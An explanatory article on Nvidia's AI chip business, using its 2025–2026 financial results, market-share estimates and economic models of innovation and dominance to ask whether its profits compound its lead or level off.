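# How far an AI hardware leader's profits can reinforce its lead, and why the effect is expected to level off

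## The leading AI chip maker, its profits and the argument that they compound

Nvidia is an American company that designs processors for artificial intelligence, and it sells more of them, at a larger profit, than anyone else. In the three months to 25 October 2026 it earned $65.3 billion after tax. Profits that large can pay for research, factory capacity that rivals also want, software that ties developers to Nvidia's chips, and even its own customers' purchases. If this spending widens Nvidia's lead, and a wider lead brings in more profit, the two reinforce each other in a profit loop. How much the loop can help Nvidia, and for how long, depends partly on how the industry makes and sells these chips.

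### From design to data centre

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training AI models (adjusting them on data) and running them afterwards, which the industry calls inference. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers together. An accelerator has thousands of small cores that work on the grid at the same time, and Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, put the gain over an ordinary processor at several orders of magnitude. The two best-known kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia sells, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU).

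Nvidia and AMD design their chips and have other firms manufacture them. Broadcom partners with large buyers, including Google, that want custom chips, meaning accelerators that the buyers design for themselves.

The chip designs go to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other companies. The main one is TSMC in Taiwan. A leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that its owner also needs expertise that is hard to copy, because a plant is profitable only if enough of its chips work.

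A fast processor is of little use if it spends its time waiting for data, so memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Three companies make most of it. Advanced packaging, which has itself become difficult engineering, joins the processor and memory into a single module. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes a recent Broadcom product that combines four computing dies (a die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer), a fifth die for input and output, and six HBM modules. The same packaging platform can hold twelve memory stacks and more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon, compared with a limit of roughly 2,500 for the conventional method.

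Server builders such as Dell, Supermicro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise put the modules into racks, along with networking, power and cooling equipment. Nvidia now designs much of the rack too. Its current product, Vera Rubin NVL72, links 72 GPUs so they behave like one machine.

Most of the racks go to hyperscalers, the few very large cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Smaller cloud firms, governments and ordinary companies buy the rest, and AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of what they use. Google is both a customer of Nvidia and its largest competitor. It held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to its TPUs.

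Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main hardware segments as oligopolies, in which a few dominant firms earn high margins and are protected by barriers to entry. Nvidia therefore buys from suppliers that have pricing power of their own. It sells to some of the richest companies in the world, several of which already design chips. Both suppliers and customers can try to take some of Nvidia's profit.

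### A year of results

NVIDIA published its results for the third quarter of fiscal 2027 on 17 November 2026. (Its fiscal year ends in January, so fiscal 2027 is mostly calendar 2026.) The table compares these results with those for the same quarter a year earlier (NVIDIA, 2025).

| | Quarter to 26 October 2025 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $57.0bn | $115.8bn | +103% |
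| of which data centres | $51.2bn | $107.6bn | +110% |
| Gross margin | 73.4% | 74.8% | +1.4 points |
| Operating expenses | $5.8bn | $9.2bn | +57% |
| Operating income | $36.0bn | $77.5bn | +115% |
| Net income | $31.9bn | $65.3bn | +105% |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product. Operating income is what remains after also subtracting research and overheads. Of every $100 in sales in the latest quarter, about $25 went on making the product and $8 on research and overheads, leaving $67 in operating income. A year earlier the split was $27, $10 and $63.

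Most of the extra profit came from extra sales. If Nvidia had kept only $63 of every $100 in revenue, as it did the year before, its operating income would still have risen to about $73 billion, which is roughly nine-tenths of the actual rise. The remaining tenth came from a slightly better gross margin and from expenses that grew about half as fast as revenue. The accounts alone cannot show how much of the sales growth came from a stronger advantage over competitors and how much from a sudden doubling of demand for computing.

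Operating income is also a better figure to watch than net income, which includes gains on Nvidia's shareholdings in other companies. Those gains were about $1.35 billion in the year-earlier quarter and have little to do with how well its chips sell.

Nvidia's management expects revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* by the industry analyst Kerravala (2026). It expects the margin to slip to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), a reprint of the company's announcement. Nvidia also pays out a good part of the money, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the third quarter.

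### The argument that profits compound

One of the clearer statements of the idea comes from someone arguing against the company's shares. In January 2025 Jeffrey Emanuel, who has worked in both computer science and investment analysis, published an essay called "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock", a short position being a bet that a share price will fall. Willison (2025), in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, summarises it. Emanuel divides Nvidia's advantage into four parts:

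- reliable drivers for Linux, the operating system that most data centres run;
- CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which has become the industry standard;
- fast links between GPUs, a technology Nvidia gained by buying the networking firm Mellanox;
- a flywheel, in which enormous profits pay for more research and development.

Emanuel then argues that each part is under threat, CUDA for example from newer tools that let the same program run on several makers' chips. The objection to the flywheel is the most interesting of these, because it starts from the same fact as the flywheel itself. Margins of 75% to 90% on some products pay for a great deal of research at Nvidia. They also give Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google an excellent reason to design their own chips. (The upper end of that range can only describe individual products, since the company as a whole reports about 75%.)

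By August 2026 the emphasis had moved from research to finance. Axios' *Nvidia almighty* calls the company supplier, banker and kingmaker to the AI industry, and describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which profits from chips finance the next round of demand for chips. Axios cites a count by the data firm PitchBook of more than $750 billion in AI investments, financing deals and partnerships that involve Nvidia, though such deals can consist largely of other people's money. Axios also reports critics' view that the arrangement looks circular, because Nvidia helps to fund customers who then spend heavily on its hardware.

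Nvidia makes its own version of this argument. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, listed three capabilities that "reinforce one another": Nvidia's chips run every leading AI model; the company has expanded from selling chips to selling nearly everything in a data centre; and CUDA and that complete system attract buyers who would never design their own chips, such as governments and mid-sized companies. Kress also described a second loop, which runs through the AI labs. More computing gives a lab better models, which bring in users and revenue, and the revenue pays for more computing. Labs are growing faster than lenders will finance them, so Nvidia has put nearly $50 billion into them to keep what Kress called the "flywheel" turning.

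A year earlier, in the announcement of the 2025 results, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had spoken of a "virtuous cycle of AI". He meant the spread of AI to more start-ups, industries and countries, which is a looser idea than compounding profits. Such a cycle would help every seller of AI chips and does not depend on Nvidia's profits.

Kerravala instead attributes Nvidia's protection against competitors to the systems, software and supply chain built around its chips, which take thousands of engineers and years of planning. In this view, the chips themselves were never the source of that protection. If Kerravala is right, profit helps Nvidia most when the company spends it on assets that build up over time, and it helps slowly. The product plan already runs to 2028, so much of what Nvidia earned this autumn will affect chips that customers cannot buy for some years.

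These accounts overlap without being the same claim. Put together, they give four channels through which profit could return as more profit.

| Channel | What the profit buys | How it should come back |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Engineers, test chips and computing time for the next generation | A better chip sells in larger numbers or at a higher price |
| Capacity | Binding orders for foundry, memory and packaging output, years ahead | Nvidia can deliver when rivals cannot |
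| Software | Tools and support for developers who use CUDA | Customers find it costly to leave |
| Customer financing | Shareholdings, guarantees and similar support for buyers | Firms short of cash can still order Nvidia's chips |

Each channel works only if the money buys a real advantage and that advantage raises profit by enough to matter. Emanuel's point about margins challenges the second condition. The research may well succeed, but the high price of the resulting chip may still lead customers to work on a replacement. None of these accounts quantifies either effect, so they show that a loop is plausible but not that it is strong.

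### Profit, share and lead

People who say that Nvidia's dominance compounds can mean that its profits, its market share, or its technical lead keeps growing. The technical lead is how much more computing a customer gets per dollar, or per watt, from Nvidia than from the best alternative. The three often move together, but they don't have to.

Suppose customers spend $100 billion on AI chips in one year, and $80 billion of that goes to the leader. If half of the leader's revenue is profit, it earns $40 billion. Some years later, customers spend $250 billion, and the leader sells $160 billion worth of chips at the same margin. Its profit has doubled to $80 billion, but its share has fallen from 80% to 64%, and its rivals' sales have grown from $20 billion to $90 billion.

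The technical lead could have grown or shrunk in the meantime. For example, the leader's chip might once have given twice as much computing per dollar as the next best and now give only a third more. Sales could still match the figures above if customers wanted more chips than all the sellers together could supply. Nvidia told investors in August that supply would limit it until at least the end of fiscal 2028. Conversely, a leader that cut its prices sharply to win customers back might gain share and lose profit.

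Market share is harder to measure than profit because chips can be counted in more than one way. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into equivalents of the H100, the most widely used Nvidia GPU in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. On this measure, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia at about 65.5% of the capacity shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google shipped about a third as much as Nvidia, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei were far behind. These figures are less precise than they look, because most of Epoch AI's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The estimates also rest on chip specifications, which performance on real workloads does not always match.

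Nvidia will tend to look bigger when measured by spending than by computing capacity, because Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs differently. It values an Nvidia chip at what the customer pays, which includes Nvidia's large margin. It values a TPU at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, because Google does not sell the chip to itself at a profit. A GPU and a TPU of equal computing power can therefore add very different amounts to total spending. Epoch AI plans to adjust its prices as Google sells TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

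Nvidia uses "share" in yet another sense. When Kress said in August that the company was expanding its share, part of the evidence was revenue per gigawatt of electrical power, the usual measure of a big data centre's size. Nvidia could sell about $18 billion of equipment per gigawatt with its Hopper generation, and can sell about $40 billion with Vera Rubin. On the same call, Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt at around $30 billion five years ago and $60 billion now. By those round numbers, Nvidia's part of the cost rose modestly, from 60% to 67%, and most of the extra revenue came from the doubling of the total cost. The calculation also leaves out data centres that run on other companies' chips, which is where a loss of market share would show up.

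Claims about the technical lead need the same scrutiny. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Grace Blackwell Ultra, but Grace Blackwell Ultra is Nvidia's own previous product, so the figure measures Nvidia's progress rather than its lead over rivals, which may have improved too. Nvidia does make a comparison with a competitor for Groq 3 LPX, a system for very fast responses, which it says produces nearly four times as many tokens (the word fragments a language model generates) per second as the next best alternative. Huang told investors on the same call that this speed comes with lower throughput and a higher cost per token, so the faster system may not produce more tokens per dollar than its rivals.

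The four channels also affect different things. Research directly affects Nvidia's technical lead. Reserved capacity can raise its market share during a shortage even if its chips are no better than the alternatives, and software can keep customers from switching while the technical lead shrinks. Customer financing can add to sales and profit for years without improving the chips.

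## When a profit loop feeds itself and when it dies out

A lasting 10% rise in Nvidia's profit could pay for more research, which could lead to better chips and raise profit again. The total rise depends on how much extra profit each round adds. Suppose the first round adds another 5% of the original profit, the next 2.5%, the one after that 1.25%, and so on, halving each time. The total rise then settles at 20%.

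The loop gain, G, is the percentage rise in profit that comes back after one pass for each 1% put in. In this example it is 0.5. For any G below 1, the total is

10% × (1 + G + G² + G³ + …) = 10% / (1 − G)

When G is 1, every pass adds another 10%, so the total keeps growing. When G is above 1, each pass adds more than the one before, and the loop feeds itself. When G is below 1, the additions shrink and die out, but the company keeps the gains already made. The formula adds percentages instead of compounding them, which is accurate enough for small changes. It also applies to losses, so if G is 0.5, an initial 10% fall in profit ends as a 20% fall.

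A stronger loop takes longer to reach its full effect. If each pass takes two years, which is optimistic for a new chip, a loop with a gain of 0.5 produces most of its effect within four years. With a gain of 0.8, the total effect is much larger, at 50%, but reaching nine-tenths of it takes about ten passes, or twenty years, and little in the chip industry stays the same for that long.

### Three links in the chain

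For the research channel, the gain is the product of three numbers:

- ρ (rho), the percentage rise in research spending for each 1% more profit;
- λ (lambda), the percentage gain in the technical lead for each 1% more research;
- the percentage gain in profit for each 1% more lead.

The last of these depends on how customers react. Let A be the technical lead in computing per dollar, expressed as a ratio to the best alternative. A standard formula for the leader's market share, s, is

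s = A^ε / (1 + A^ε)

where ε (epsilon) measures how sharply customers respond to a difference in value. If the chips are equally good, A is 1 and the leader gets half the market. If the leader's chips are twice as good, it gets 80% when ε is 2 and 94% when ε is 4. Some customers always buy elsewhere, perhaps because their workload is unusual or they want a second supplier.

To find how share responds to the lead, take logarithms: ln s = ε ln A − ln(1 + A^ε). Differentiating with respect to ln A gives ε − εs, so a 1% larger lead raises the leader's share by

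ε(1 − s) per cent

The term in brackets is the part of the market that rivals still hold, which is the only place new customers can come from. It shrinks to zero as the leader's share approaches 100%. If the size of the market and the profit margin stay fixed, profit rises in step with share, and the whole loop gain is

G = ρ × λ × ε × (1 − s)

This fall in the gain as the leader grows is called saturation. The table shows it for ρ = 1, λ = 0.5 and ε = 2, which are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Nobody has measured these values for Nvidia.

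| Leader's share at the start | Loop gain | Multiplier, 1/(1 − G) | A 10% rise in profit ends as | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 5 | 50% | 27% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.67 | 16.7% | 64% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.11 | 11.1% | 91% |

All three rows assume equally productive research and equally responsive customers, yet the loop adds a lot to a rise in the small firm's profit and almost nothing to a rise in the dominant firm's. This counts against the claim that dominance compounds. Nvidia's share of about 65% of the computing capacity shipped in late 2025 would put its gain at roughly 0.35, so a 10% rise in profit would grow to about 15%.

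If customers are more responsive (ε = 4), the gain doubles at every share, to 1.6 at 20%, 0.8 at 60% and 0.2 at 90%. It equals 1 at a share of 50%, and below that the loop feeds itself. A firm balanced at 20% that gets a small push climbs past 50%, gains less with each pass, and settles near 80%. A small setback would instead send the same firm towards zero. A loop this strong can decide which firm becomes dominant, possibly by luck, but it still dies out once the firm is large.

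The size of the market also limits how much a leader's sales can grow. A firm with 65% of a fixed-size market can raise its sales by at most 54%, even if every rival disappears. Any larger rise in profit has to come from higher prices, lower costs or a bigger market.

### Prices, rivals and growth

The formula leaves all of these out. Higher prices are the most serious omission, because they can keep profit growing after market share stops growing. If a chip does 1% more work and sells for 1% more, customers get the same computing per dollar, so the leader's share does not change. But the leader's revenue per chip rises by 1%, and all of the increase is profit. For a company that keeps $67 of every $100 in sales as operating income, as Nvidia did in its latest quarter, operating income rises by about 1.5%. With the same ρ and λ as before, the loop gain from higher prices is 0.75, whether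 the leader has 20% or 90% of the market.

So profit can keep growing after market share levels off if the leader raises prices. But prices can only rise so far, because each increase gives customers more reason to design their own chips, which was Emanuel's objection to the flywheel.

Since A is a ratio, the leader's extra research spending does not widen its lead if rivals fully match the increase. If they raise their own research by half as much in percentage terms, and it is equally productive, the loop gain halves at every share. A rival that depends on chip sales might instead have to cut research as it loses customers, which would strengthen the leader's loop. This could happen to AMD, whereas Google and Amazon can pay for chip design out of their other businesses.

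Market growth can make a weak loop look strong. If sales of AI chips rise by 30% and every firm keeps its share and margin, the leader's profit rises by 30% even if the loop contributes nothing. Its rivals also have 30% more to spend, so the lead need not change.

### What the leader stands to lose

Leaders and rivals choose how much to invest, and economists have studied for decades which of them has more reason to invest. They disagree, mostly because they start from different assumptions about the market.

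*Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the best-known reason to expect a leader to relax. It compares what a cost-cutting invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who can license it to a competitive industry. Suppose the monopolist earns $20 billion now and would earn $100 billion with the invention, a gain of $80 billion. The inventor has no monopoly profit to replace, so if the cost cut is large enough to make the old method irrelevant, royalties bring in the full $100 billion. Economists call this the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit replaces its old profit.

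The effect is proportionally stronger for small improvements. Arrow showed that as the improvement gets smaller, the ratio between the two incentives approaches the ratio of competitive output to monopoly output, which is two to one when demand is a straight line.

Arrow's monopolist is unusually safe, however, because nobody else can invent. Arrow regarded a leader that newcomers could challenge with their own inventions as "more nearly competitive than monopolistic". Nvidia is much closer to this. If it held back a new chip to protect sales of the old one, Google or AMD could take the business. Even a secure monopolist may have good reason to develop new products, rather than cheaper ways of making existing ones. *Product Innovation Incentives* describes a model in which monopoly gives a stronger incentive than duopoly whenever the new product is better than the old one.

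In 1982, Gilbert and Newbery let a newcomer compete for the invention and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Arrow. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) explain the reasoning in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. Suppose a monopolist earns $100, but price competition would leave each firm with $35 if a newcomer entered. The monopolist would pay up to $65 to keep the newcomer out, while the newcomer would pay at most $35 to get in. This outbidding, called pre-emption, happens as long as two competing firms earn less in total than one monopolist.

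Gilbert and Newbery's argument needs a contest that one firm can win outright. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that chance plays no part in their race, so any advantage, however small, is enough to shut a rival out. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the argument also assumes firms cannot sell their patents. If they can, the more efficient developer always wins the race. The argument fits AI accelerators badly for a more basic reason, which is that no single patent covers them, and Google, Amazon and AMD can all build one at the same time.

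The stakes are also different when the newcomer is a customer. At a gross margin of 75%, a chip that Nvidia sells for $40,000 costs it $10,000 to make. If Google could make an equivalent chip for $15,000, ignoring design costs, each one it made instead of buying from Nvidia would save Google $25,000 and cost Nvidia $30,000 in profit. In the textbook case, entry destroys profit because buyers get lower prices. Here, Nvidia has little advantage in the bidding because the entrant is the buyer and keeps most of the money.

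### Why a larger seller may invest more

A simpler force does favour Nvidia. Cutting the cost of a chip by $100 is worth $800 million to a firm that sells eight million of them and $100 million to a firm that sells one million. Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, built a general model around this idea. A better or cheaper product raises both the number of units a firm sells and the profit on each, and each of these makes the other more valuable. Leaders therefore invest more than laggards if:

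- a firm's own investment reduces its rivals' reason to invest;
- a stronger rival also reduces that reason, while a firm's own strength increases it;
- further improvement does not cost the leader much more than it costs the others.

The result holds most clearly when firms ignore the distant future or fix their plans in advance. Fixed plans are a fairly realistic assumption, since Nvidia plans its products years ahead. The result can fail when more than two firms look far ahead and respond to one another.

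Athey and Schmutzler also assume that firms differ only in how far they have progressed, so any firm would earn the same profit in the leader's position. This assumption fits AI chips poorly. Google builds accelerators largely to avoid paying another company's profit margin, and would have reason to do so even if it never sold any.

In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) studied how hard two rivals work as the gap between them changes. One of several effects they found is that competition tends to move towards the situation where the firms' combined profit is highest. If a dominant firm and a weak rival earn more in total than two equal firms would, the leader has more to gain by pulling away than the laggard has to lose by falling back, so the leader works harder.

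*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) then left that force out. In its model, the two firms' total profit is fixed, the leader's profit is capped, and each firm chooses only which line of research to follow. A leader that is far ahead has little more to win and a lot to lose, so it tries to copy its rival's research so that they succeed or fail together. The laggard wants to avoid this, so it takes a different path even if that path is slightly less promising, and on average it falls further behind. Cabral compares this to a sailing match in which the leading boat matches the other's moves.

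The share formula has the same kind of maximum, so a leader near 100% would have the same reason to play safe. But Cabral's result depends on having only two players and nearly equally promising paths. With more than two boats, the best sailing strategy is much more complicated, and Cabral suspects the same is true of research races. Nvidia has several rivals with different designs and cannot easily cover them all.

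Experience can also help the larger seller. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, studied two firms whose costs fall with every sale. They found conditions under which dominance reinforces itself, since the firm ahead can charge less, make the next sale and cut its costs again. They also constructed cases where this does not happen, in which learning ends after two sales. Where dominance builds up most strongly, the firms would be better off without the learning curve, presumably because they cut prices so much to win early sales. In this model, a growing market share does not necessarily mean growing profit.

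Nvidia does not manufacture its own chips, which weakens the parallel. Much of the knowledge gained from producing them stays at TSMC, which also makes chips for Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia is more likely to keep what it learns about designing chips, software and whole racks.

*Aggressive leaders* (Etro, 2006) covers markets that new firms can enter freely. In these markets, the leader invests heavily in cutting costs, produces more complementary products, and prices below its rivals. Nvidia does supply a lot around its chips, including networking and software, but its 75% gross margin does not suggest that it is trying to keep prices low.

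### Why leads can shrink

A leader can invest more than anyone else and still lose market share. Athey and Schmutzler call it weak increasing dominance when the leader invests more, and strong increasing dominance when its share also rises. The difference depends on whether investment takes customers from rivals or brings new customers into the market. In the simplest version of their model, all firms share equally in any new demand that general progress creates. Suppose a leader sells 80 units and a rival sells 20. If both improve their chips equally and customers buy 20 more units, each firm sells 10 of them, so the leader's sales rise to 90 but its share falls from 80% to 75%. Rising profit with a falling share is a natural outcome for AI chips because cheaper computing mostly creates new uses, whereas advertising, for example, mostly takes customers from rivals.

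Advantages also wear out. Athey and Schmutzler note that if this happens quickly enough, market shares can drift towards equality even though the leader invests more in every period. A chip that was the best on the market three years ago does little for its maker's sales today, though an advantage in software lasts longer.

Switching costs can also work against dominance. Athey and Schmutzler describe a model by Beggs and Klemperer in which customers stay with their first supplier. A firm with many loyal customers loses a lot by cutting its price, because those customers would have paid the old price. Its smaller rival has less to lose, so it competes harder for new customers and the gap closes. If CUDA works like this, it protects Nvidia's profits while making Nvidia compete less aggressively for new customers.

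Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, give the best-known model of catching up. In each industry two firms are either level or one step apart. Neither can get two steps ahead, because when a leader innovates its rival automatically learns the leader's previous technology. Firms that are level do research to escape competition, and they do more when competition is fierce. Their rate of innovation is

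√(h² + 2Δπ) − h

where π is the profit from being one step ahead, h is the rate at which laggards catch up by copying, and Δ is the intensity of competition, from ½ (full collusion) to 1. With π = 0.5 and h = 0.2, moving from full collusion to full competition raises the rate from 0.53 to 0.82. A laggard's rate falls from 0.42 to 0.29, because drawing level is worth less when level firms compete hard. Easy copying discourages everyone: if h rises to 1, the rate for level firms under full competition halves, to 0.41.

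Together, the two responses produce the paper's famous inverted U. More competition raises innovation up to a point and then lowers it, as industries spend more of their time with one discouraged firm trailing another. Aghion and colleagues found this shape in the patents of 311 British companies from 1973 to 1994, where innovation peaked at a profit margin of about 5%. Nvidia's operating margin is 67%, so we can infer very little about the company from the British data.

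The leader in this model does no research, because the model's rules don't let anyone get two steps ahead. Nvidia plainly does research, but the model's reasoning about copying is still useful. The faster others can reproduce an advance, the less a leader gains from making it.

These models differ mainly over whether a wider gap increases the firms' total profit, how quickly rivals can copy the leader, and whether the leader would have to sacrifice existing sales. In AI chips, Nvidia's large sales and long-term planning favour growing dominance, since large sales make each improvement valuable. But several rivals can invent at once, customers with their own chips keep the savings, and each generation of chips ages quickly. It is reasonable to expect Nvidia to keep outspending its competitors on research without necessarily gaining market share.

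Evidence from other hardware is mixed as well. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) fits a model to the PC processor market and estimates that quality would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD. Processors last for years, so a monopolist has to keep improving them to persuade its own customers to upgrade. But Goettler and Gordon found that competition speeds up innovation in markets that are growing fast, or where buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. Nvidia's data-centre revenue doubled in a year, so AI chips are probably one of these markets.

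Griffith and Van Reenen report Igami's study of hard disk makers from 1981 to 1998, which found that established makers innovated less than entrants despite having lower costs and a motive to pre-empt them. The established makers did not want to undercut their existing products, much as Arrow would have predicted.

### A firm that can borrow

The loop described so far depends on more profit leading to more research. In a footnote, Griffith and Van Reenen raise the obvious objection that a firm with a profitable idea could borrow the money or sell a stake to a venture capitalist. Its past profits would then make no difference to how much research it did. The firm and its rivals would each fund every project that promised a good return and no others.

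This would not reduce ρ to zero. A firm that expects to sell more chips has more to gain from improving them, so its research could still rise with profit without depending on the cash. But the money itself would give the leader no advantage.

The objection is strong in Nvidia's case. In the third quarter, Nvidia returned about three times as much to shareholders as it spent on research and overheads together. A company short of money for research would be unlikely to do that. Nvidia's operating expenses also grew only about half as fast as its operating income over the year. Even if higher profit caused all of that extra spending, and research grew in line with the total, ρ would be about 0.5, which would halve every loop gain in the table.

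The usual reply is that outsiders are bad at financing research, for several reasons that Arrow gave. Nobody can predict a research project's result from the money put into it, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. A buyer cannot judge the value of information before buying it, and a lender faces much the same problem. A large company can avoid some of these problems by paying for many small projects itself, so that it "acts as its own insurance company", though Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.

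Some evidence suggests that profits help firms innovate. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a 2020 study by Kang, which found that members of price-fixing cartels prosecuted by the US government innovated more while the cartels were operating than after the authorities broke them up. Kang attributes this to easier financing. But plenty of cash can also make managers less driven to innovate. An earlier version of the paper by Aghion and colleagues found that debt pressure may make firms innovate more, especially where competition is weak.

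Both sides can be right about different companies. Nvidia's profits give it a real advantage over a start-up with an untested chip, which may struggle to raise money. They give it much less of an advantage over Google, Amazon or Microsoft, which can pay for research out of their own earnings. The AI labs, which are among Nvidia's customers, have the clearest shortage of cash, so an extra dollar of Nvidia's profit may do more to support demand for its chips than to improve them.

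## From profit to research: what more spending buys

Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the three months to 26 July 2026, 64% more than a year earlier. In its quarterly filing, the company attributed the rise mainly to computing infrastructure, where spending went up 127%, and to pay, which went up 30%. Pay rose partly because of hiring and partly because the company paid more per employee, so the research staff probably grew by less than 30%, much more slowly than the budget.

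### How money becomes a chip

Architects begin work on an accelerator by deciding how to divide the silicon between arithmetic, memory and the links that move data. Engineers then write the circuits as code and simulate them extensively, because a fault found after manufacturing can delay the chip by months. The foundry makes a small batch of test chips, which the engineers check for faults the simulations missed. Software teams work alongside them so that programs run well on the chip when it goes on sale. For a system like Vera Rubin, Nvidia also has to design the networking chips and the rack.

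More money pays for more engineers, more simulation and more test chips. It does little to shorten the months a foundry needs to process a wafer, but it lets a company develop several generations of chips at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists a new Nvidia architecture every two years from 2010 to 2016. By November 2025, Kress was describing an "annual product cadence" on NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). A chip takes longer than a year to develop, so yearly releases need overlapping teams.

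Releasing a new chip every year instead of every two benefits customers by cutting the average age of the newest one on sale from a year to six months. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that computing per dollar improved by about 41% a year, and at that rate a chip six months newer provides about 19% more computing for the same money. But rivals can speed up too. AMD released a new top data-centre GPU in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025.

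### Spreading the bill over more sales

Designing a chip costs the same whether the company sells one million or ten million. Cohen and Klepper's *A Reprise of Size and R&D* (1996) uses this kind of fixed cost to explain why large firms do so much research. A firm with more sales can spread the cost over more units, so it can afford projects that would lose money for a smaller one. Because the large firm also funds these less productive projects, its average research dollar achieves less. Cohen and Klepper thought this was why large firms tend to produce fewer innovations per dollar of research, and did not see it as a sign of bad management.

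Filings by NVIDIA and AMD show how different the burden is. The quarters end about a month apart.

| | Nvidia research | Share of revenue | AMD research | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | $3.4bn | 9.7% | $1.6bn | 24.0% |
| Autumn 2025 | $4.7bn | 8.3% | $2.1bn | 23.1% |

In autumn 2025 Nvidia had six times AMD's revenue and spent a little over twice as much on research. AMD's research budget also covers processors for PCs, servers and game consoles, so the gap in research on AI chips is probably wider.

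The difference has grown since. AMD had revenue of $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with a gross margin of 54% and operating income of $2.8 billion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%*, 2026). That leaves about $4.4 billion for research and overheads, against Nvidia's $9.2 billion. To match the $7.1 billion Nvidia spent on research alone in its July quarter, AMD would have had to spend 53% of its revenue, nearly its entire gross margin.

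Broadcom is harder to compare. According to its annual report, it spent $9.3 billion on research in fiscal 2024, or 18% of its $51.6 billion revenue, but much of that spending went to a large software business. Its customers also do part of the design work on custom chips.

Sutton (1991), in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, explains why a bigger market does not always have room for more firms. If research makes a product better and buyers care a lot about quality, the existing firms respond to a bigger market by spending more on research. This raises the cost of competing, so the number of serious competitors stays small. Sutton called these costs endogenous sunk costs because the firms themselves decide how much to spend. The theory gives a good reason to expect few sellers of AI chips, but it does not predict that one of them will keep pulling ahead. It also suggests that some of Nvidia's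 extra research spending only keeps it level with a standard that has risen for everyone.

The benefit of spreading research costs over more sales also shrinks as sales grow. Nvidia spent about 7% of its revenue on research in the July quarter. If sales doubled and the research budget stayed the same, Nvidia would save less than 4% of revenue, and another doubling would save less than 2%.

Large customers can also reach the scale needed to design their own chips. In the earlier example, Google saved $25,000 on each chip it made instead of buying from Nvidia, before design costs. If design and software cost $2 billion a year, Google would break even at 80,000 chips a year. Nvidia would still have a much lower design cost per chip, but that would no longer be enough to stop Google from making its own.

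### Whether cash is what holds research back

In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia's operations brought in $74.4 billion in cash after paying for research, according to the accounts it published in August (NVIDIA, 2026). The company spent $39.0 billion of this on share buybacks and $6.3 billion on dividends, together more than three times the $13.4 billion it spent on research. It also bought $42.4 billion of shares in other companies and raised $24.9 billion in new debt. With this much cash and credit, Nvidia could pay for far more research.

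The pattern continued in the third quarter, when shareholders received $28.1 billion, more than twice the $12.7 billion that Kress reported a year earlier in a commentary reproduced by Boardroom Alpha.

Very little extra profit goes to research. Nvidia's operating income in the July quarter was $35.3 billion higher than a year earlier, and its research spending was $2.8 billion higher, or 8 cents for each extra dollar of operating income. Research spending rose 64% and operating income 124%, so ρ, the percentage rise in research spending for each 1% rise in profit, is about 0.5, close to the earlier estimate from total expenses. This probably overstates the effect of profit on research, because booming demand raised both.

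A possible reply is that research lags behind profit, because profit can double in a year but a good engineering team takes longer to build. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter offers some support. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports that the company expects operating expenses of about $11.0 billion, up 20% from the previous quarter, on revenue of $130 billion, up 12%. The quarter has an extra week, which raises both figures, but expenses are still expected to grow faster than revenue.

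However, the lag would have to be long. Research has fallen as a share of revenue for two years, from 9.7% to 8.3% and then to about 7%. In September, Nvidia's board added $150 billion to the amount the company may spend on buybacks, and Nvidia reported that $227.3 billion of the total remained in October. That would pay for eight years of research at the July quarter's rate. The board has not promised to spend it all on buybacks, but it evidently doesn't expect to need most of the money for research soon.

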